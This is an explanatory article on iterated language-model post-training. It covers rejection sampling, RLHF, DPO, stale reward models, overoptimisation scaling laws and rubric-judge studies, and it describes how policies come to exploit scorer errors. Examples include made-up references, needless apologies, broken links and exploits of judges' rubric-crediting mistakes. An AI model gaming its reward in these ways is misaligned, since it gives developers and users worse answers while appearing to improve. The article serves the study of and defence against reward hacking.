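# How errors and reward exploitation build up over repeated rounds of language model post-training

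## How repeated rounds of post-training work

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and writes by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. In post-training, developers show the model good answers, or reward it for producing them, until it behaves like an assistant or a problem solver.

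Developers seldom do post-training in one pass. In each round, the current model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and developers train a new version on the best. The new version then writes the answers for the next round. Interconnects, a newsletter on language-model training, counted five rounds of preference training for Meta's Llama 2, four for Nvidia's Nemotron and six for Llama 3.1. It gave two practical reasons for using rounds: annotation companies deliver their data in batches, and a team can use a series of small training runs to check whether it is on track before all the data has arrived.

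A deeper reason to repeat post-training is that a better model writes better training examples. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defining property of self-improving systems: each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". This applies to bad results too, since whatever one version gets wrong can end up in the next version's training data.

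### One round, step by step

A round starts with prompts, which human annotators may write or developers may select from a large pool for their useful difficulty. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes a typical filter, which selects problems based on the current model's success rate. The model first tries each problem 16 times, and developers keep the problem only if between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeed, because a problem that the model always or never solves provides almost no training signal.

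The model then answers each prompt, usually several times. Developers call the model in this role the policy, a reinforcement learning (RL) term for a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. Answers generated by the current policy are on-policy data. In practice, answers from slightly older versions of the policy may also count, because large systems generate answers and train in parallel. Microsoft AI, for example, accepts answers from policies up to 40 training steps old and discards older ones.

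Next comes scoring. In mathematics and programming a verifier, an ordinary program, can often do it by comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, and there developers use a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons of answers to give each answer a score. The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model from statistics. If an annotator saw answers $y_c$ and $y_r$ and chose $y_c$, the model puts the probability of that choice at

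$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, used this loss, with an extra margin for pairs where annotators found one answer much better.

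The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 4 from one reward model cannot be compared with a 4 from its successor. The comparisons also come from answers written by a particular policy, and the reward model extrapolates when it scores answers unlike those. A reward model is stale when it learned from an earlier policy's outputs and now scores a later policy.

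Developers can also prompt a language model to score or compare answers without special training. A model used this way is called a judge. If the judge is the policy itself or a closely related model, it may show self-preference bias, a tendency to rate its own or similar outputs higher than their quality warrants. Some scorers combine features of both designs. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team trained a model to output directly which of two answers is better. They ran it with the answers in both orders to cancel any position bias, and found this approach more robust than a Bradley-Terry reward model.

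Developers can then use the scores to change the policy in several ways. The simplest is best-of-n selection, in which they sample $n$ answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. When the kept answers become training data, the procedure is called rejection sampling. The training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. SFT raises the probability of every token in a kept answer, including those that had nothing to do with the high score.

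Reinforcement learning does without a fixed set of examples. The policy writes answers, the scorer rates them, and a small update to the weights makes the above-average answers more probable and the others less so. The updated policy then writes again. In the older form of this method the reward includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model as it stood before RL:

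$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference. At 2 nats, an answer written by the policy is typically about seven times as probable under the policy as under the reference ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). Touvron and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, so a move of 10 nats lowered a small model's reward by 0.1 points. They used the penalty partly to keep training stable and partly to guard against reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.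 In their case, that meant answers that the reward model scored highly but people rated poorly.

Recent pipelines have mostly dropped the KL penalty or made it very small. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* sets the coefficient to 0.00001 for prompts that the reward model scores and to zero for prompts with a verifier, on the ground that the policy explores better without the penalty. *GLM-4.5* (2025), which describes a model for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, leaves the KL term out of its reasoning RL.

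Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when the result goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly, using pairs of better and worse answers:

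$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

A member of Meta's Llama 3 team, whom Interconnects quotes, described their whole loop as rejection sampling, SFT and DPO.

At the end of a round, developers choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, to carry into the next one. For tasks with checkable answers, they often report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and sometimes pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem on one try in five has a pass@8 of $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. For other tasks, they need a measure that the training did not optimise. Experimenters use a gold reward, a trusted score that stands in for human judgement. Overoptimisation is training past the point where higher reward-model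 scores go with better answers.

### Llama 2-Chat, V1 to V5

Meta's chat version of Llama 2 is an early, well-documented example of the loop. Touvron and colleagues began with SFT on 27,540 annotated examples. They then moved their effort to comparisons because they noticed that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers from different variants of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and used them to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Before training each new version of the chat model, it collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers.

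Five versions followed, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Up to V4, the team used only rejection sampling. The latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model scored them, and the top answer became the new target for fine-tuning. After that, the team applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Each new version started from the base model, so V3 did not inherit V2's weights, but the answers it was trained on came only from V2. After V3 got worse at rhyming, the team also trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones. Mixing in data from earlier rounds is called replay.

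Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models were trained on the selected answers. Any pattern in the large model's answers could therefore spread to the smaller models. The reward models selected the training answers, supplied the reward for PPO and helped to choose among candidate models within each iteration. Human evaluation was used only for major versions.

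### How current pipelines feed RL back into SFT

In many reports from 2025 and 2026, developers explore with RL and then use SFT on the results to produce a better starting model. DeepSeek-R1 was an early case. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), its developers used 600,000 correct reasoning answers from an RL checkpoint in a later SFT stage.

ByteDance repeated the same step in a cycle to train Seed1.5-VL, a model that takes images and video as well as text. The first SFT model learned long step-by-step reasoning from a small, admittedly low-quality set of examples, and RL then improved it. The team ran the RL model on harder prompts, added its correct answers to the data for the next SFT model, and started RL again from that model. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* reports four such rounds, with consistent improvements.

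In this cycle, the same verifiers supplied the reward during RL and later decided which answers entered the SFT data, so an answer that wrongly passed the first check would also pass the second. They scored only the final answer, so when it passed, the reasoning before it entered the SFT data without being scored. ByteDance also added hand-written pattern filters for endless repetition, overthinking and other odd language, but such filters catch only problems that someone has already noticed.

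On a larger scale, Microsoft AI collects answers generated during RL, uses about a million of them for SFT on a checkpoint that has had no RL, and resumes RL from the result. This lets the team carry progress over to a newer pretrained model, recover from a collapsed run, or drop samples that show reward hacking. *GLM-4.5* describes much the same cycle for agent tasks. RL runs for a set number of steps or until performance levels off, the RL model's answers replace the original SFT data, and a new SFT model goes through a harder stage of RL.

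Some current pipelines don't loop like this. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single sequence in which twelve specialist models act as teachers for one final model. A pipeline that runs once per release can still be part of a slower loop. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a round of SFT after RL closes gaps found in evaluation, and user feedback on each release starts the process again.

### Restarting or continuing

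Much of what happens to a fault over several rounds turns on one engineering choice. Write $\theta_t$ for the policy's weights after round $t$ and $D_t$ for the data selected from its answers. A developer can restart every round from the same early checkpoint $\theta_0$, or continue from the last policy:

$$\text{restart: } \theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_0, D_t) \qquad\qquad \text{continue: } \theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_t, D_t).$$

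If a new round restarts from an earlier checkpoint, the old policy affects the new one only through its sampled answers and their scores. If training continues from the old policy's weights, the new policy also starts with everything else in those weights, even what never appeared in a sampled answer.

Some developers restart training each round, while others continue from the previous checkpoint. Llama 2-Chat and MAI-Thinking-1 used restarts. *EvolveSearch* (2025) combines restarts with replay, since each SFT stage trains the base model on filtered answers from the current and earlier iterations. In *DRIFT* (2025), a method for learning from dissatisfied users, each iteration continues from the previous checkpoint. *Limite 1B* (2026) falls between the two, averaging the weights from before and after an SFT stage and continuing from the average. ByteDance does not specify which weights each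 SFT release of Seed1.5-VL started from.

Continuing takes less compute than restarting, because the model has nothing to relearn. But damage can get into the weights before anyone notices it, which is one reason to restart. When small numerical errors made a run collapse, Microsoft AI often could not fix it just by going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, because some of the instability was already there many steps earlier. SFT on a clean checkpoint removed the instability and kept the progress. This is good evidence about numerical damage, but it doesn't settle whether a learned habit would also disappear, since the answers used for SFT can contain the habit. *LLM2LLM* (2024) found another advantage of restarting. In its tests on small datasets, restarting gave up to 9% better accuracy than continuing, probably because a model that sees the same few examples every round overfits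 to them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested both options experimentally.

The choice also affects the KL penalty, if there is one. If $\pi_0$ is always the original model, the penalty applies to the policy's total divergence from that model. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, the penalty applies only to the change made in that round, not to the change accumulated over all rounds.

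### Weights, data and scorer

A fault can persist from one round to the next in the weights, in the data or in the scorer. In a hypothetical case, a policy has learned to add made-up page references to its answers, and the reward model scores those answers slightly too high.

The habit of making up references is in the policy's weights, so the next round inherits it if training continues from them. A restart removes the habit from the weights, but the answers with made-up references may still be in the SFT set, and a restarted model will learn from them. Data can stay in use after the model that wrote it has been replaced, as with the smaller Llama 2-Chat models and Microsoft's newer base models, and replay reuses old data deliberately. Even if the developers clean the data too, the reward model still scores made-up references too highly, so the first time the new policy happens to produce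 one, RL will make the next one more likely.

A fault in any of these places can spread to the others. Some of this happens through the normal steps of a round: the policy's weights produce the data, SFT trains new weights on that data, and RL trains the scorer's errors directly into the weights. Other routes are less obvious. In the *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the RL model answers the SFT prompts again, and a new answer replaces the reference answer if the reward model scores it higher. Answers that the reward model wrongly prefers therefore enter the SFT data. ByteDance's latest reward models rank answers in advance to guide annotators, whose rankings are then used to train reward models, so an error in the scorer can pass through the annotators and back into the scorer.

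The reward model can also inherit weights from the chat model. Touvron and colleagues initialised their reward models from chat checkpoints so that the reward model and policy would share the same knowledge, arguing that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour fabricated claims. The argument is sound, but shared knowledge includes shared misconceptions. Finally, a fault can reach the reward model through the comparisons if it appears in every answer. For example, if both answers in every pair contain made-up references, the annotators' choices provide no information about that fault, and the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on differences in score, does not train the reward model to penalise it.

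None of this means that a fault has to grow. Each crossing is also a filter, and what matters is which way the filter leans. Suppose that a fault appears in a fraction $p_t$ of answers, that selection keeps faulty answers $w$ times as readily as sound ones, and that the next policy reproduces the selected data exactly. Then the odds multiply by $w$ every round:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = w\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

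A fault that starts at 1% rises to 24% after five rounds if the scorer has $w = 2$, and falls to 0.03% if it has $w = 1/2$. Real training is messier because models do not copy their data exactly and $w$ changes whenever the policy or the scorer does.

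## How a model exploits a reward model that has fallen out of date

The ratio $w$, which determines whether a fault grows from round to round, can change even when the scorer stays the same, because a scorer's accuracy depends on the answers it scores. A reward model may reliably give low scores to made-up references like those in its training data, but score a new kind too highly once the policy starts writing it.

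Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with annotators on held-out human comparisons. This check misses the problem because those comparisons come from the same earlier policy as the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that predicting well on that policy's answers doesn't guarantee good predictions once the policy has changed. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the reward model's error "decision-dependent" because optimising the policy determines where the reward model has to extrapolate.

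### Errors among the best-scoring answers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters for Anthropic's early assistants. Their final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between the initial model's answers. Agreement fell to 70% for answers picked by best-of-n selection and to 67% for answers from RL-trained policies. The team gives three reasons why accuracy falls among high-scoring answers: good answers are harder to tell apart, their scores tend to be close together, and the dataset contains few of them. This reward model had trained on comparisons from all three sources. A reward model trained only on the initial model's answers would presumably have been less accurate on answers from the RL-trained policies.

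Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then chose the more harmful of two, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but seldom what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Earlier in the project, this shortage of good examples led many policies to give the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from.

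Sparse data would do limited harm if its effects were spread evenly, since overrated and underrated answers would roughly cancel out. Optimisation prevents this by making the overrated answers more common and the underrated ones rarer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a mixture, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is and $s$ is a spurious component. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

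$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\alpha q(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{(1-\alpha)s(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The last factor depends only on the spurious component, and it grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the original policy's answers contains a needless apology, that the reward model scores these answers half a point too high, and that they don't otherwise differ from the rest. The best policy then apologises in 0.27% of its answers with $\beta = 0.5$ and in 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. Nobody would notice the flaw in a held-out test on the original policy's answers, because it would affect so few comparisons.

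### Scoring with the other half of the data

To see this happen without collecting new human judgements, Bai and colleagues split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies of 13 million to 52 billion parameters against one reward model and scored them with the other.

The scores from the two reward models rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Each reward model had learned from one half of the same kind of data, so the gap came from peculiarities of the training reward model's half that the policy had learned to exploit. Larger reward models were more robust to this exploitation than smaller ones.

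The team acknowledged that the test can only find errors that the two reward models do not share. In the same work, they reported that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Both halves of the data would probably contain this preference, so both reward models would reward fake links and their scores would agree.

The team had crowdworkers compare snapshots of its final policies and converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. These ratings were well below the ones predicted from reward-model scores. Much of the gap arose because the two tests used different conversations. In the automatic scoring, a policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworker tests the snapshots wrote the earlier replies too. A reward model can therefore become unreliable when the prompts change,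 as well as when the answers do.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping the whole course of overoptimisation, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which they did not optimise directly.

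The gold reward $R$ followed one simple curve for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

$d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, where the gold reward is set to zero. It uses a square root because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change. Bai and colleagues had already found that the training reward rose roughly linearly with $d$. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy.

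In the best-of-n law, $a$ is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the start, and $b$ is how quickly that rate declines. The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, or $d^2 = 6.25$ nats. Best-of-n selection moves a policy by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about four nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold reward well when they tested it at up to 60,000.

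In the RL law, $a$ is the gold reward at a distance of one nat, and $b$ again controls the decline. The peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so the team doubts it holds there. RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, so the two methods' KL distances are not comparable. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak.

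Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. They link $a$ to ordinary noise. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, picking answers with high proxy scores partly means picking answers with high noise. When the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises on average by only half a point for each point gained on the proxy. This puts $a$ below the slope of the proxy score, but noise like this cannot make the gold score fall. The gold score can fall only if its relationship to the proxy score breaks down outside the proxy's training data, and the team attributes most of $b$ to this. In their example, a proxy trained on answers where longer was always better keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

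Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while for RL the same $a$ fitted every size. A better reward model therefore mostly postponed the decline. More data also helped if it was new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size barely beat chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons brought no improvement, but training on 8,000 different ones did.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with.

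The most practically important result is that, in these experiments, the KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL distance. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping early. The penalty also allowed a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The team warned that this finding could be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more generally, the recent pipelines that have dropped the penalty have lost little protection, as long as something else stops the run in time.

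These laws come from experiments with GPT-3 models in which the gold reward was itself a reward model, so they don't account for differences between the gold score and what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The overall shape of the laws has held up in later work, though the exact formulas may not. According to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, later researchers found similar declines even with DPO, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues also extended the RL law, in theory, to several rounds with a new reward model in each.

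### Correcting the reward model without new labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the problem as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. In this case, the inputs are the policy's answers and the rule is what annotators prefer.

Let $L_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with weights $\theta$ on pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. Training on unlimited comparisons from the first policy $\pi_1$ produces the weights $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. The best weights for scoring a later policy $\pi_i$ are the $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$. By definition,

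$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

and in general the two are equal only while the policy has not moved. The gap exists because no reward model can represent human preferences exactly. Each one has to compromise, and it fits best where its training data is densest. Collecting more comparisons from the old policy makes the fit more precise in the old place, so even unlimited data of that kind would not close the gap.

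In a small demonstration, a reward model with only four hidden units was trained to predict a bumpy reward over a square. It was accurate near the starting policy but quickly became inaccurate as the policy moved, so the true reward rose and then fell.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce. The weight for a pair is

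$$v(x, y_c, y_r) = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}.$$

On average, the weighted loss on old pairs equals the ordinary loss on new ones, so the method needs no new answers or annotations. In the toy problem, three stages of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum.

The difficulty is the size of the weights. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the retrained weights $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

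$$L_{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \le 4V\,\mathfrak{R}_N + V C \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one of them, $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is, and $V$ is the largest weight. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, but it is proportional to $V$, which can be enormous. When a policy has moved 10 nats, one of its typical answers is about 22,000 times as probable as before, and a pair of them gets a weight of nearly 500 million. A few comparisons would then drown out the rest.

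For language models, the team therefore blended the two policies in the weights' denominator, then flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times less probable still gets a weight of about 0.99. Every 100,000 training samples, they retrained the reward model, made the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset PPO's value network, which estimates expected reward.

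The results were good. The table shows the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model preferred to the dataset's reference answers.

| Task and policy | Standard RL | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
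| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several training runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both annotator and judge, the summarisation win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

It is less clear that reweighting caused the improvement. In a separate comparison of single runs, standard PPO won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain came from a change that left the reward model unchanged and let the policy move further from the answers that the reward model had learned from. The original penalty may have been too strong. Loosening it improved standard PPO, though not to the level of the full method. The theory convincingly explains why a stale reward model fails, but these experiments are weaker evidence that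 reweighting old data repairs it.

Reweighting also cannot give the reward model an example of people rejecting a policy's new trick if none of the old comparisons contains that trick. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead lets the reward model adapt to the policy's changing internal activations, after finding that these differ clearly between overoptimised and normal answers.

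### A fixed judge and a moving policy

Recent pipelines often score open-ended answers with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as naming a particular symptom, and gives each a weight. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable this reward remains during training. Its judges stayed fixed while the policy changed, but they were general-purpose models that had not been trained on an earlier policy's outputs, so they were not stale in the strict sense.

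The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a panel of three frontier models that they did not use in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

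Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the weighted share of criteria the judge had started crediting since the previous check that all three panel members rejected. This share measures errors in individual criteria that the policy has just learned to get credit for. It does not directly measure how many whole answers were wrong.

With the weak judge, the share of wrong new credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The weak judge's reward rose steeply throughout, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not prevent the problems seen with the weak judge.

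A more capable policy did not help either. The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and in both the share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each setting had only one training run, but similar results across three model sizes make a fluke unlikely.

Part of the rise may occur because correct new credits become rarer as a policy runs out of real improvements, so wrong ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. But an outside test suggests that quality did fall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the weak-judge policy improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-judge policy reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

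The policy exploited the same kinds of grading mistakes throughout training, in nearly constant proportions. When the team sorted more than 53,000 wrong credits by cause, the most common mistake was giving credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Others included crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or one that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

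Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a signal that needs only the policy itself. They call it the self-internalization gap, or self-gap. The policy first answers each prompt with the rubric $C$ in view. The team then measures how probable those answers are when the same policy cannot see the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}\right].$$

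The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it. The gap should keep closing if training is teaching the policy to meet the criteria, but stall or widen if the policy is instead learning to satisfy a judge that checks them poorly.

In the four main runs, the self-gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the self-gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across all three model sizes, stopping at the self-gap's peak gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best possible. Stopping at the training reward's peak left it 0.45% to 1.81% below, because the training reward kept rising until near the end of the run. Both losses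 are small because the panel's reward levelled off without collapsing, so the self-gap was useful mainly because it gave a warning.

The self-gap uses the rubric as its standard, so it cannot detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid.

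## Retraining the reward model between rounds

An outdated reward model scores answers unreliably when they differ from those it was trained on, so developers retrain it on newer answers. Researchers call this iterated RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generates two or more answers to every prompt in a batch, and annotators pick the best one. The developers combine these comparisons with earlier ones and train a new reward model on the full set. They then train the policy against that reward model and use the updated policy to generate answers for the next round.

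Retraining the reward model gives annotators a chance to reject exploits the policy has newly learned, which reweighting old comparisons cannot do. However, it requires new labels every round. The newest comparisons also come from the policy as it was before that round's training, so the reward model starts to become outdated again as soon as the training begins.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

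Bai and colleagues used an early version of this procedure in 2022 because they had too few comparisons between good answers. A policy trained to get high scores should write good answers, so they had crowdworkers compare its outputs. They mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks. They trained each week's policy in a new run rather than continuing to train the previous week's policy.

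The helpfulness data had three parts: 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, 52,000 of answers picked by best-of-n selection (usually with $n = 16$), and 22,000 of answers from the weekly RL policies. Nearly all of the 44,000 harmlessness comparisons used answers from the initial model, and none used answers from the RL policies. The weekly updates therefore added no harmlessness data, even though earlier policies had already reached the limits of what the harmlessness data covered.

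The team also worried that RL makes a policy's answers more alike, so comparisons from a single policy would cover a narrow range of answers. It partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, from different weeks and different points within a training run. This also let the team see which snapshots crowdworkers liked best.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data to those trained without it. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy with a reward model that learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and another with a reward model that learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly among the initial model, best-of-n selection and the RL policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers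 clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data.

This is good evidence that new comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones. It does not show how much the RL policies' answers contributed, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n selection. The team also thought its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, so the newer labels may have been more accurate too.

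Retraining did not restore the reward model's accuracy to its starting level. The final reward model's accuracy still fell from 74% to 67% as the answers got better.

Meta's weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat served the same purpose. Its team warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly without exposure to the latest model's answers. The team also kept training the reward model on the old comparisons and on public datasets. Each batch included answers from both the new version and the previous one, which added variety and let the team compare the two versions without extra work. As a check, the team also scored its models with a separate reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and the team suggested that the regular updates might be the reason. This is a guess, because the team had no version without updates to compare against.

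### The multi-round law

Gao and colleagues worked out what their single-round law for RL implies for this kind of schedule. Suppose that a policy moves a total distance $d$ from its starting point, in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round then covers a distance of $d/k$ and adds $(d/k)\,(a - b\log(d/k))$ to the gold reward. Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$R = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

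The gain over a single round is $b\,d\log k$, which is largest when the policy moves far (large $d$) and the reward model deteriorates quickly (large $b$).

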